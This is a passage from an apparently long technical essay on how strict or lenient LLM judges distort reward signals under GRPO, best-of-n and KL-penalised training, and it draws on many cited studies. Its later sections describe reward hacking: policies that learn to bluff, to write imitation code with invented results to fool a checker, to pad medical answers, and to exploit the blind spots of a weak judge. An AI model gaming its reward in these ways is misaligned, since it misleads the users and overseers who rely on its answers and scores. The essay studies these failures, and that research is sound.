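The personas might have mattered so little because the judge had a reference answer. If the correct answer is 42 and the response says 41, a judge has little discretion, whether it was told to be generous or harsh.

A reference answer does not by itself make a judge reliable. The judges in the two computing exams had a reference solution, and many still stopped grading or gave marks that were far too low. Every judge in *SLMJury* also had a reference answer, including the two whose accuracy fell by more than ten points.

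A better version of the explanation is that instructions matter less when the task leaves the judge little to decide. A reference solution for a neural network doesn't determine how many points a half-working submission deserves. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, and its results give this some support. The strict persona lowered the accuracy of its immediate verdicts by only 0.12 points, but the strict preamble made it give zero to every student in both exams. However, the two instructions were worded differently, and a ban on partial credit has little effect when the only verdicts are correct and incorrect.

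*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests the role of discretion more directly. Four AI judges labelled items safe or unsafe, first under a strict rubric and then under a lenient one. Depending on the judge, 32% to 70.5% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. Verdicts on ambiguous items changed more often than verdicts on clear ones, by 3 to 20 percentage points. So discretion matters, but at least 30% of the verdicts on clear items also changed. These changes aren't necessarily mistakes, because the new rubric set a different standard.

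Reference answers can also affect severity. When Habibullah and colleagues removed the reference solution from Gemini Flash-Lite's neutral prompt, the model's marks in the first exam went from 1.78 points too low to 3.30 too high. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) gave five judges reference answers with a stated score from 1 to 5. References with full marks generally brought the judges' scores closer to human scores. When the reference had a score of 1 to 4, three of the judges tended to give scores close to that score.

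Habibullah and colleagues removed the reference solution only under the neutral preamble, so their results can't show whether the reference reduced the effect of the strict preamble. Testing that would require giving the same judges the strict preamble with and without a reference solution.

### What the full range of scores shows

In a small test, Overton's *LLM-as-a-Judge* compared whole distributions of scores under an ordinary prompt and a harsh one. GPT-OSS 120B scored explanations that four models had written while classifying the sentiment of 400 texts, using a scale of 1 to 5 on nine criteria, such as fluency and coherence. The ordinary prompt already asked for very critical evaluations, but the harsh one told the judge to be "an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator" and repeated the point twice.

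The average score fell by 0.15 to 0.25 points, depending on which model had written the explanations, and the drop varied by criterion. Relevance scores stayed within 0.01 of the maximum of 5. Coherence scores fell by 0.39 to 0.53 points for three of the models, but by 1.23 for GPT-OSS's own explanations, from 4.86 to 3.63. On the other eight criteria, all four models lost an average of about 0.12 or 0.13 points, so GPT-OSS's larger overall drop came mainly from coherence.

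The harsh prompt also spread the scores more widely, which Overton sees as an improvement on the "nice" judgements of the ordinary prompt. It may be, since the ordinary scores were bunched near 5. But scores near the top of a scale will usually spread out when something lowers them, even if it lowers them at random. Overton had no trusted scores for the same explanations, so we can't know whether the judge now tells good work from bad more accurately.

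The distribution of scores can also stay roughly the same while many individual scores change. Li and colleagues reversed or shuffled the order of the levels in a rubric, or labelled them with letters or Roman numerals instead of ordinary numbers. Between 16% and 52% of the scores changed, depending on the judge, the edit and the set of answers. On the two sets for which they plotted distributions, most judges still gave each score roughly as often as before. Comparing each answer's scores before and after the edit would reveal these changes.

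### Feedback from a strict judge and a lenient one

A judge's severity can also affect the advice it gives. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this with questions from Swiss law exams in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*. They gave both judges the same prompt, which did not tell them to be strict or lenient. DeepSeek-V3 still scored answers lower than Qwen3-32B did, by an average of 1 to 6 points out of 100, depending on which of four models had written the answers.

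The researchers used each judge to improve the instructions given to these four models, without changing the models' weights. In each of six rounds, a model answered some questions, and the judge scored the answers and commented on them. The model then used its weakest answers to rewrite its own instructions, and the best version was kept for the next round.

Instructions developed with the lenient judge raised that judge's scores by 4.20 to 6.74 points, and those developed with the strict judge raised the strict judge's scores by 2.79 to 5.97. The lenient judge's instructions also transferred better. They raised the strict judge's scores by 3.50 to 12.06 points, while the strict judge's instructions raised the lenient judge's scores by 1.00 to 5.77. For three of the four models, the strict judge preferred answers written under the lenient judge's instructions to those written under its own.

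Elganayni and colleagues think this happened because the judges flagged different kinds of fault. The strict judge mostly criticised things that should not have been in an answer, which led to narrow instructions such as "Exclude unmentioned factual elements". The lenient judge mostly pointed out what was missing, which led to general advice about structuring a legal analysis. If they are right, the kind of fault a judge flags may matter more than how many points it takes off.

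The evidence for an effect of severity is weak. The study has only two judges, and they are separate models that could differ in many other ways. The researchers checked the legal quality of the answers to only ten questions, chosen because their scores had risen most. All of the improved answers were longer than the originals, so the judges may have partly rewarded length. To separate severity from other differences between the models, a study could give one judge a strict prompt and then a lenient one, and have lawyers mark the resulting answers.

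## Which scoring distortions survive the training algorithm

Habibullah and colleagues' strict preamble lowered the exam marks Gemini Flash-Lite gave by an average of 3.66 points, but it made Llama 3.1 8B give almost every student zero. Most training algorithms respond to differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. If these judges supplied the rewards, Gemini's roughly constant drop would therefore hardly affect the policy, while Llama's zeros would leave it almost nothing to learn from. Some algebra shows which distortions cancel under each algorithm.

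### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Many training methods raise the reward while penalising the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of writing answer y, π(y) the trained policy's probability, and r(y) the reward. The method looks for the policy with the highest average value of

r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

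over the answers the policy writes. β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, rearrange the formula as r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z and substitute it into the first expression, which becomes β ln Z − β ln(π(y)/π\*(y)). The average of this is β ln Z minus β times the divergence between π and π\*, so it is highest when the two are the same.

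If the judge adds a constant c to every reward for this prompt, it multiplies both Z and each exp(r(y)/β) by exp(c/β), so the constant cancels. The constant can differ between prompts. A judge that subtracts a larger constant from all answers to a hard question than from all answers to an easy one leads to the same policy as a judge that subtracts the same constant from both.

A change of slope does affect the trained policy. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so the policy stays closer to the starting model. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 1. After training, the odds of the better answer are e to 1, a probability of 73%. If the judge takes two points off both answers, the probability is still 73%, but if the judge halves the gap between them, it is only 62%. Compression therefore weakens the effect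 of training without changing which answers it favours, and a lower β can compensate.

### Eight answers in a GRPO group

GRPO removes both the offset and the slope, because it calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a judge reports a × score + b instead of the score, where a is positive, the average becomes a × average + b and the standard deviation becomes a × standard deviation, so the subtraction removes b and the division removes a. GRPO usually has a drift penalty too, but it normalises the scores before applying the penalty, so compressing the scores doesn't change their weight relative to the penalty.

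Some variants of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO, subtract the average score but do not divide by the standard deviation, so they remove a judge's offset but not its slope. A judge with half the slope then halves every advantage, which makes the updates smaller. If the judge compresses scores on some prompts more than others, the prompts with more compressed scores have less influence on training. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch of prompts does not fix this, because it removes only a slope that all the prompts share.

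To see what GRPO leaves in place, suppose a policy writes eight answers whose true qualities, out of 10, are 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The table shows each answer's advantage under different judges:

| Judge | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | −1.51 | −0.99 | −0.46 | −0.46 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 1.12 | 1.64 |
| Takes off 2 points | −1.51 | −0.99 | −0.46 | −0.46 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 1.12 | 1.64 |
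| Adds 3 points, up to a maximum of 10 | −1.77 | −1.06 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Gives zero to anything below 8 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.59 | 1.86 |
| Slope of 0.2, rounded to whole numbers | −2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Adds 3 points to the second 5 for its length | −1.64 | −1.13 | −0.63 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 1.39 |

Subtracting 2 from every score changes nothing. Adding 3 would also change nothing if the scale went high enough, but the top three answers all get the maximum score. GRPO then reinforces the answer of quality 7 as strongly as the answer of quality 9, so the policy doesn't learn to prefer the better one.

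The judge that gives zero to anything below 8 does more damage in this group. The answers of quality 6 and 7 were above average, but GRPO makes them less probable, and it discourages the 7 exactly as much as the 3. A policy that usually writes answers of quality 3 gets no extra reward for improving them to 7.

The compressed judge would produce the same advantages as the accurate one if it could give fractional scores such as 5.4 and 6.6. But its scores are rounded to one 5, six 6s and one 7, so GRPO learns only from the best and worst answers.

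In the last row, the long answer of quality 5 earns the same advantage as the answer of quality 8. The extra points also raise the group average, so the advantage of the answer of quality 6 falls from slightly positive to slightly negative, although its score hasn't changed. *SetGRPO* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of effect by having one AI judge score the same groups of answers twice. A disagreement about one answer changed the advantages of the others too. In a test that kept groups at random, the two sets of scores pushed the policy in opposing directions in 15.4% of the groups kept.

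### When only the order matters

In best-of-n selection, a policy writes n answers and developers keep the one with the highest score, either to show to the user or to add to a set of training examples. Only the order of the scores matters, so a judge could square every score, or stretch the top half of the scale, without changing the winner. The same is true of GRPO when each group has two answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation then preserves only which answer scored higher.

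| Method | Offset | Slope | Other changes that keep the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy under a drift penalty | Cancels | Same as changing β | Remain |
| GRPO | Cancels | Cancels | Remain |
| Dr. GRPO | Cancels | Changes the size of updates | Remain |
| GRPO with two answers per group | Cancels | Cancels | Cancel |
| Best-of-n | Cancels | Cancels | Cancel |
| Keeping every answer above a fixed pass mark | Remains | Remains | Remain |

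Ties are still a problem for best-of-n. With the judge that adds 3 points, the answers of quality 7, 8 and 9 all score 10, so the choice between them has to depend on something other than quality. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) resolves ties by taking the answer that the policy wrote first. Its judges scored answers to medical and science questions from 0 to 100. By a separate grader's marks, the answers they chose from sets of four were on average 7.8 points better than a single answer, and those they chose from sets of 40 were 17.2 points better. The judges could therefore still find better answers in large sets, but these averages don't show how often ties made them miss the best one.

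With a fixed pass mark, however, an offset changes which answers the policy learns from. Suppose a developer trains the policy to imitate every answer that scores at least 7. An accurate judge would pass three of the eight answers above. A judge that takes off 2 points would pass only the best, and one that adds 3 would pass seven, including an answer of quality 4. Across many prompts, the severe judge would also pass fewer answers to difficult questions, because good answers to them are rarer. Keeping the top three answers to each prompt would remove the effect of an offset, but the policy would then train on bad answers when it had written nothing better.

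### Noise and tiny differences

Compression can do harm even when GRPO cancels the slope. Dividing by a small standard deviation restores the scores' usual spread but also enlarges the judge's random errors. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives how often such errors give an advantage the wrong sign. We can apply the same reasoning to an answer one standard deviation above average in the group of eight. If each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, this answer gets a negative advantage about 2% of the time from a judge with a slope of 1 and about 34% of the time from a judge with a slope of 0.2. Most answers are closer to the average, so their advantages have the wrong sign more often.

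GRPO can also turn a trivial difference in scores into a strong signal. If seven answers score 6 and one scores 6.1, the higher one has an advantage of 2.65, exactly as if it had scored 10 and the others 0. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case in a model that recommends products. The reward was the share of people who had named a recommended item, and a single vote out of 40 could produce the same advantage as a unanimous choice. Training became unstable in one setup, but the same kind of reward worked in another that controlled the length of the lists.

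### When every answer gets the same score

The policy learns nothing when every answer in a group gets the same score, whether they all pass or all fail. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the usual training curves can look normal while this happens.

With pass/fail rewards, the judge's severity affects how many groups of answers are useful for training, because the model learns only from groups that contain both passes and failures. If each answer independently passes with probability p, a group of eight contains both with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. On an easy prompt, a lenient judge might pass 95% of answers, which makes only 34% of groups useful, while a stricter judge that passes half the answers makes 99% useful. On a hard prompt, the lenient judge might pass half and the strict one 5%, which reverses these percentages. A strict judge can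 therefore keep a strong policy learning but may give a weak one no successes to learn from.

Individual rubric criteria can have the same problem. *RuACT* (2026) examines GRPO training of Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medical questions, where an answer's reward is a weighted total of pass/fail verdicts. Every answer in the group passed in 35.69% of 122,768 question-criterion pairs, and every answer failed in another 25.19%. Giving the criterion more weight in those cases would not help, because it would change every answer's reward by the same amount.

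The judge may have been right in many of these cases. But when a second AI judge scored each answer on a continuous scale, it rated the answers as different in quality in 71% of the cases where all had passed, compared with 29% of those where all had failed.

The unanimous failures usually had a different cause. The policy met these criteria in only 1.13% of new attempts, but in 91.25% when the prompt stated the criterion. So it could do what the rubric required, but without being told, it did so too rarely for GRPO to reinforce the behaviour.

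### A policy that outgrows its rubric

We expect more identical top scores as a policy improves. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in a system that trained one model both to answer prompts and to write the rubrics for judging its answers. When the two kinds of training alternated on a fixed schedule, 27% to 32% of groups had identical scores up to step 800, and 44% did at step 1,000. Each percentage comes from 100 prompts, so the final rise is large but not precisely measured.

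In Chen and colleagues' own version, which adjusts the schedule to the rewards, 24.5% of 32,653 groups contained answers with identical scores. The shared score was at least 0.8 out of 1 in 95.5% of these groups and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy had come to satisfy everything in its rubrics.

The study's figures are stronger evidence for saturation at the top of the scale than for this explanation. Around step 50, every answer scored at least 0.8 in 74.4% of groups, and by around step 700 that share had risen only to 75.8%. The share of groups with identical scores fell slightly, from 24.2% to 22.4%, although the average spread within groups also shrank. The rubrics were changing too, which may have offset the policy's improvement. But a judge that was lenient from the start would also have produced many of these high scores, and the study does not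 compare the judge's scores with trusted ones.

*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) has clearer evidence that rewards changed during training. Before training, groups of attempts at operating a phone's interface varied widely in both their average reward and the spread of their rewards. Afterwards, the rewards within many groups hardly differed, especially in groups with an average near 1.

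### Tied rewards and finer scales

Some answers in a group can tie even when the whole group doesn't. Zhang and colleagues counted ties while training two small policies with GRPO on medical and science questions. Each policy wrote eight answers per question, and one of two judges, Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B, gave a true/false verdict on each rubric criterion. Depending on the combination, 26.3% to 38.0% of pairs of answers had the same reward, and all eight rewards were identical in 2.6% to 8.4% of groups. Some ties come from adding up the verdicts, since answers with different strengths can have the same total, as *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) points out.

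A more permissive judge can create many more ties. When Zhang and colleagues had the smaller judge assess all the criteria in one call instead of separately, it passed more criteria, including more of those that three stronger models had failed. For one policy on science questions, the share of tied pairs rose from 26.3% to 63.6%, and the share of uniform groups from 2.6% to 33.8%. On medical questions, the same change raised the share of tied pairs by only 3.4 percentage points.

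Replacing true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 reduced ties in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. Policies trained on ratings did better than those trained on verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge. Yet GPT-OSS-20B's ratings agreed slightly less with the stronger models' judgements than its verdicts did. A less accurate judge may still produce a better policy if its scores separate more of the answers. Most of the gains were small. The largest with the stronger judge was from 0.557 to 0.589, on a test of long answers to research questions.

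Other results from the same experiments suggest that ties often do less harm than we might expect. When GPT-OSS-20B gave a verdict without explaining it, 38.8% of one policy's groups on medical questions were uniform, compared with 6.2% when it explained first. The resulting policies had almost the same scores on both medical tests (0.262 against 0.261, and 0.323 against 0.321). The policy trained on the science groups with 63.6% tied pairs also lost only 0.011 on one science test and 0.022 on the other. Zhang and colleagues counted ties only in the first 80 steps of one run, so later steps may have been more informative. A uniform group wastes the compute used to write and judge eight answers, but it doesn't push the policy in a wrong direction, and the other groups continue to train the policy.

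It may be possible to design the reward to keep more of the information. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) kept partial credit and used a formula intended to maintain differences within groups. Accuracy on heart-related questions rose from 0.362 before training to 0.502 with the best policy, but this comparison doesn't show how much the partial credit contributed. Asking the judge to compare answers directly is another way to break ties.

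### Severity that differs between answers

The offset cancels only if it is the same for every answer in the group. A judge's preference for long answers has no effect when all the answers in a group are equally long, but it changes the advantages when their lengths differ. If this happens in many groups, the policy can get higher rewards by writing longer answers.

Judges can also be lenient towards a particular kind of failure. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls it "Vacuous Credit" when a judge passes a general statement that lacks the information or action the rubric requires. Suppose a rubric requires a medical answer to give a specific dose. One answer gives it, and another only says to "take the appropriate dose". If the judge passes both, they get the same credit for that criterion, and the vaguer answer may get a higher total if it does slightly better on something else. Training can then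 reinforce vague answers even though the judge hasn't become more generous to specific ones.

An instruction to be strict may cause the opposite problem. Zhang and colleagues had their judges assess the same answers under three rules. The neutral rule used the ordinary prompt, the conservative rule counted a requirement as met only if this was "directly observable in the response", and the permissive rule also allowed reasonable support from the response as a whole. Fully explicit answers should lose little under the conservative rule, but answers that leave something implied could lose a lot. If so, the instruction would reward explicitness as well as quality.

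Across the neutral, conservative and permissive rules, the judge's ratings were more stable than its true/false verdicts in seven of eight settings. Asking the judge to explain its verdict afterwards also gave more stable results than asking for the explanation first. Part of the advantage of ratings comes from how stability was measured. A rating that moves by one point out of ten counts as 90% stable, but a verdict that flips counts as completely unstable. All the policies were trained under the neutral rule, so these experiments don't show what a policy would learn from the conservative or permissive judge.

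### When part of the reward bypasses the judge

An offset also matters if some answers have a fixed reward that doesn't come from the judge. For example, a developer who wants a model to admit when it doesn't know something might have a program give 0.3 points for "I don't know". If the judge gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model scores higher on average by answering whenever it has more than a 30% chance of being right.

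If the judge takes 0.2 off every answer, a correct answer earns 0.8 and a wrong one earns −0.2. The reward for "I don't know" is still 0.3, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. A uniformly severe judge would therefore teach the model to abstain more often. False rejects have a similar effect. If the judge wrongly rejects a quarter of correct answers but makes no other mistakes, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 40%.

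The slope also matters when the reward includes a fixed penalty, such as one for length. If the judge uses only half the usual spread of scores, the penalty counts twice as much relative to quality. Normalising the combined reward afterwards can't restore the intended balance.

### Mixing judges within a group

Developers may use several judges to save time or avoid relying on one model. This is harmless for GRPO if the same judge scores every answer to a given prompt. But if the answers to one prompt are split between judges, the difference in severity looks like a difference in quality. If Sunkavalli's most lenient judge scored half of a group of Portuguese essays and the strictest scored the other half, the 219-point gap between the judges could easily outweigh the real differences between the essays.

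*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the policy can't rely on the same criteria every time. Within a step, it scores all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, because scores based on different criteria would not be comparable.

If every judge scores every answer and the developer averages the scores, the judges' offsets cancel when answers are compared. Their slopes still matter, since a judge that spreads its scores widely has more influence on the average than one whose scores are close together.

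### Rewards for each step

The offset can also survive when an AI agent works through a task in steps and the judge scores each step. If the total reward is the sum of the step scores, a constant added to every score changes the total more when the agent takes more steps.

Suppose one attempt at a task takes five steps that each score 0.8, and another takes ten steps that each score 0.5. Their totals are 4 and 5, so the longer attempt scores higher. If a stricter judge takes 0.5 off every step, the totals become 1.5 and 0, and the shorter attempt scores higher. Subtracting the group average would not restore the original ranking, because the judge took 2.5 points from one attempt and 5 from the other. A lenient judge can therefore encourage unnecessary steps, and a severe one can encourage an agent to stop too early.

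In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which extra rewards can be added to any task without changing which behaviour is best. Each situation gets a number, called its potential, and the extra reward for a step is the potential after the step minus the potential before it, with an adjustment if later rewards count for less. Most of these terms cancel over a whole task, so an agent can't collect more by repeatedly returning to the same situations. A constant bonus for every step doesn't cancel when the number of steps can vary. Averaging the step scores instead of summing them removes a constant offset, but it also changes what the agent is trained to maximise.

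### Criteria judged with unequal strictness

A rubric's criteria can distort the total even if the judge treats all answers alike. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, describe the judge's score on each criterion as

score = offset + gain × (1 if the answer meets the criterion, otherwise 0) + noise

The gain is the average difference between the scores of answers that meet the criterion and those that don't. Each criterion's offset cancels when we compare two answers, because both answers receive it. The gain cancels only if both answers meet the criterion or both fail it.

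Suppose a rubric has four criteria that should count equally. On three of them, the judge gives 6 if an answer meets the criterion and 4 if it doesn't. On the fourth, it gives 9 or 1. An answer that meets only the first three scores 6 + 6 + 6 + 1 = 19, while an answer that meets only the fourth scores 4 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 21. The answer that meets one criterion ranks above the one that meets three, and GRPO's normalisation of the total can't reverse their order.

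Fan and colleagues tested this on answers with trusted labels for every criterion. With Mistral-7B as the judge, total scores correctly ranked 99.00% of pairs in which one answer met more criteria than the other when the unequal gains favoured the better answer, but only 86.44% when they favoured the worse one. Setting official weights for the criteria did not reliably help, because a criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by its gain.

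Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain can make the rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues did this using the trusted labels, the share of groups with every pair in the right order fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. Raising a small gain means enlarging that criterion's scores, which also enlarges their noise. So it may be better to leave a criterion with little influence if the judge barely separates good answers from bad on it.

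*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that unequal spread among rewards can distort a policy. In a very large group with several unrelated rewards, the correlation between each reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has little effect on training.

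They then trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one automatic measure of accuracy and another of readability as rewards. Readability scores varied more. Ordinary GRPO raised Llama 3.2 3B's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model wrote a simple English sentence instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model to the original in only 35.6% of comparisons. When they normalised each reward separately before adding them, it preferred the trained model in 68.8%.

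The two methods equalise different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Fan and colleagues' finding that equal gains make rankings worse. Ichihara and colleagues equalised the total spread of each reward, including its noise, while Fan and colleagues equalised only the difference between success and failure, which could leave some criteria much noisier than others. Separate normalisation also works best when each reward is informative, because giving mostly noisy scores the same spread as the others gives their noise more influence.

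Fan and colleagues had more success with limiting extreme scores. For each group, their method estimates a typical low score and a typical high score and moves anything outside that range to the nearest end. They used these clipped scores to train Mistral-7B with GRPO, with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. On a writing test marked by a separate model, the trained model averaged 52.24 out of 100 over three runs, compared with 45.83 for training on the original scores and 43.32 before training. Clipping removes some real differences between answers at the extremes, but in this experiment that did less harm than letting one extreme score outweigh several milder ones.

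## What models learn from judges that give credit too easily

A false accept in a one-off evaluation makes one score too high, but in training it also makes the policy more likely to write that answer and others like it, which gives the judge more chances to repeat the mistake. The judge's error rate at the end of training can therefore be much higher than the rate measured beforehand.

Suppose a policy makes an honest attempt at 95% of questions and bluffs on the other 5%. Its honest answers are right 40% of the time, and the judge always marks them correctly. The bluffs are never right, but the judge accepts 60% of them. False accepts make up only 3% of all verdicts, so the judge looks very accurate. But a bluff earns 0.6 points on average and an honest answer only 0.4, so training favours bluffing. If the policy ends up bluffing every time, false accepts make up 60% of the same judge's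 verdicts. The average reward rises from 0.41 to 0.60, while the share of right answers falls from 38% to zero.

False rejects often become rarer during training. If a judge wrongly rejects correct answers in one format, the policy gets more reward by switching to another.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built errors into an otherwise perfect checker of arithmetic answers. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the policy learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate. When it accepted answers that were close but wrong, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and the policy stopped improving. The worst results came from rewarding any answer that contained the word "python". The policy learned to write imitation code with an invented result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

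The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much it harmed the trained policy. In one test, accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer, instead of both, lowered the checker's initial false-accept rate but made the trained policy worse.

The damage also depends on how often the policy already makes the mistake that the judge overlooks. If a judge accepts one kind of bad answer 90% of the time, but the policy writes it only once in 10,000 attempts, that kind earns about one reward per 10,000 attempts. A kind that the judge accepts only 30% of the time earns about 30 rewards over the same number of attempts if the policy writes it once in 100. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied these two rates to predict which flaw in a judge a policy would exploit first. The prediction was right in all 12 of their main runs in which a policy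 exploited a flaw, while a prediction based only on how often the judge accepted each kind of bad answer was right in six. They trained the bad answers into the starting models because such answers were otherwise too rare for training to make them common. Of two related judges, policies exploited the more accurate one in all three runs and the other in only one.

### A weak judge and a strong one

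Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this process with real AI judges. They first had several candidates decide whether answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions met each criterion in a rubric. They compared these verdicts with the majority view of a panel made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives each kind of error as a share of all verdicts:

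| Judge | Medicine, false accepts | Medicine, false rejects | Science, false accepts | Science, false rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All five accept too much on balance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, reports the same tendency among AI models that check answers, with exceptions such as AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

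Mahmoud and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in each subject, once with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. They defined an exploitation rate to measure how much of the credit the policy gained during training was undeserved. Every 25 training steps, they tested the policy on 300 questions and identified the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, weighted by the rubric, that all three panel members reject. If the new credits are worth 100 points and the panel unanimously rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

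Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge run in medicine with policies of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

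The starting value of 39% doesn't conflict with the 10.3% in the table. Most criteria were unmet at first, so false accepts made up a larger share of the credits than of all verdicts. The rise is more informative, though some of it may come from chance variation between answers, which accounts for more of the new credits as real improvements run out. But chance variation wouldn't explain why the weak judge's scores and the panel's scores moved apart. The weak judge's scores kept rising until about the end of training, while the panel's scores in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36.

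HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, showed a similar decline:

| Training step | Trained on the weak judge | Trained on the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

For the first 200 steps, the weak judge was almost as useful as the strong one. The policy then lost about a fifth of its gains (the paper reports 25%, but its scores work out to 19%). It still ended training better than it started.

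Mahmoud and colleagues could detect this decline from the policy's probabilities, but not from the weak judge's scores. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

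### Three kinds of undeserved credit

The four runs produced 53,447 undeserved credits. Mahmoud and colleagues used AI models to explain each one and sort the explanations, which fell into three groups of similar size:

- **Partial credit treated as full credit (36.0%).** The criterion asks for at least three symptoms, for example, and the answer lists two.
- **Unstated content treated as stated (34.6%).** The criterion requires advice to see a doctor if a fever persists, and the answer only calls a persistent fever worrying.
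- **The right topic treated as the right claim (29.4%).** The criterion requires a specific fact about how blood changes in pregnancy, and the answer says only that it changes.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but both overlooked the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. Those proportions hardly changed during training, so the policy seems to have made more of the mistakes the judge already overlooked rather than finding new kinds.

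### Faults that the rubric leaves out

A better judge can apply a rubric more accurately, but it can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after training on the strong judge in medicine. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The panel also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

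| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of false claims rose with the total number of claims. These correlations don't prove that the rubrics' balance caused the decline. But on HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults, the same model's overall rating fell by only 0.24.

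In both subjects, overall quality fell less than half as much under the strong judge as under the weak judge. But even in science, where the strong judge did best, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers overall in only 37.6% of comparisons when it judged alone and without the rubric.

*Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler omission at LinkedIn, where a small model was trained to turn a member's profile into a short job-search query that would also suit other people with similar qualifications. An early rubric didn't penalise copying from the profile, and the model learned to copy. Its queries averaged 106 characters, compared with 14 to 18 for the models trained without that rubric. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average score from an independent judge fell from 0.595 before this training to −0.646 after it.

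### Claiming to have met the criteria

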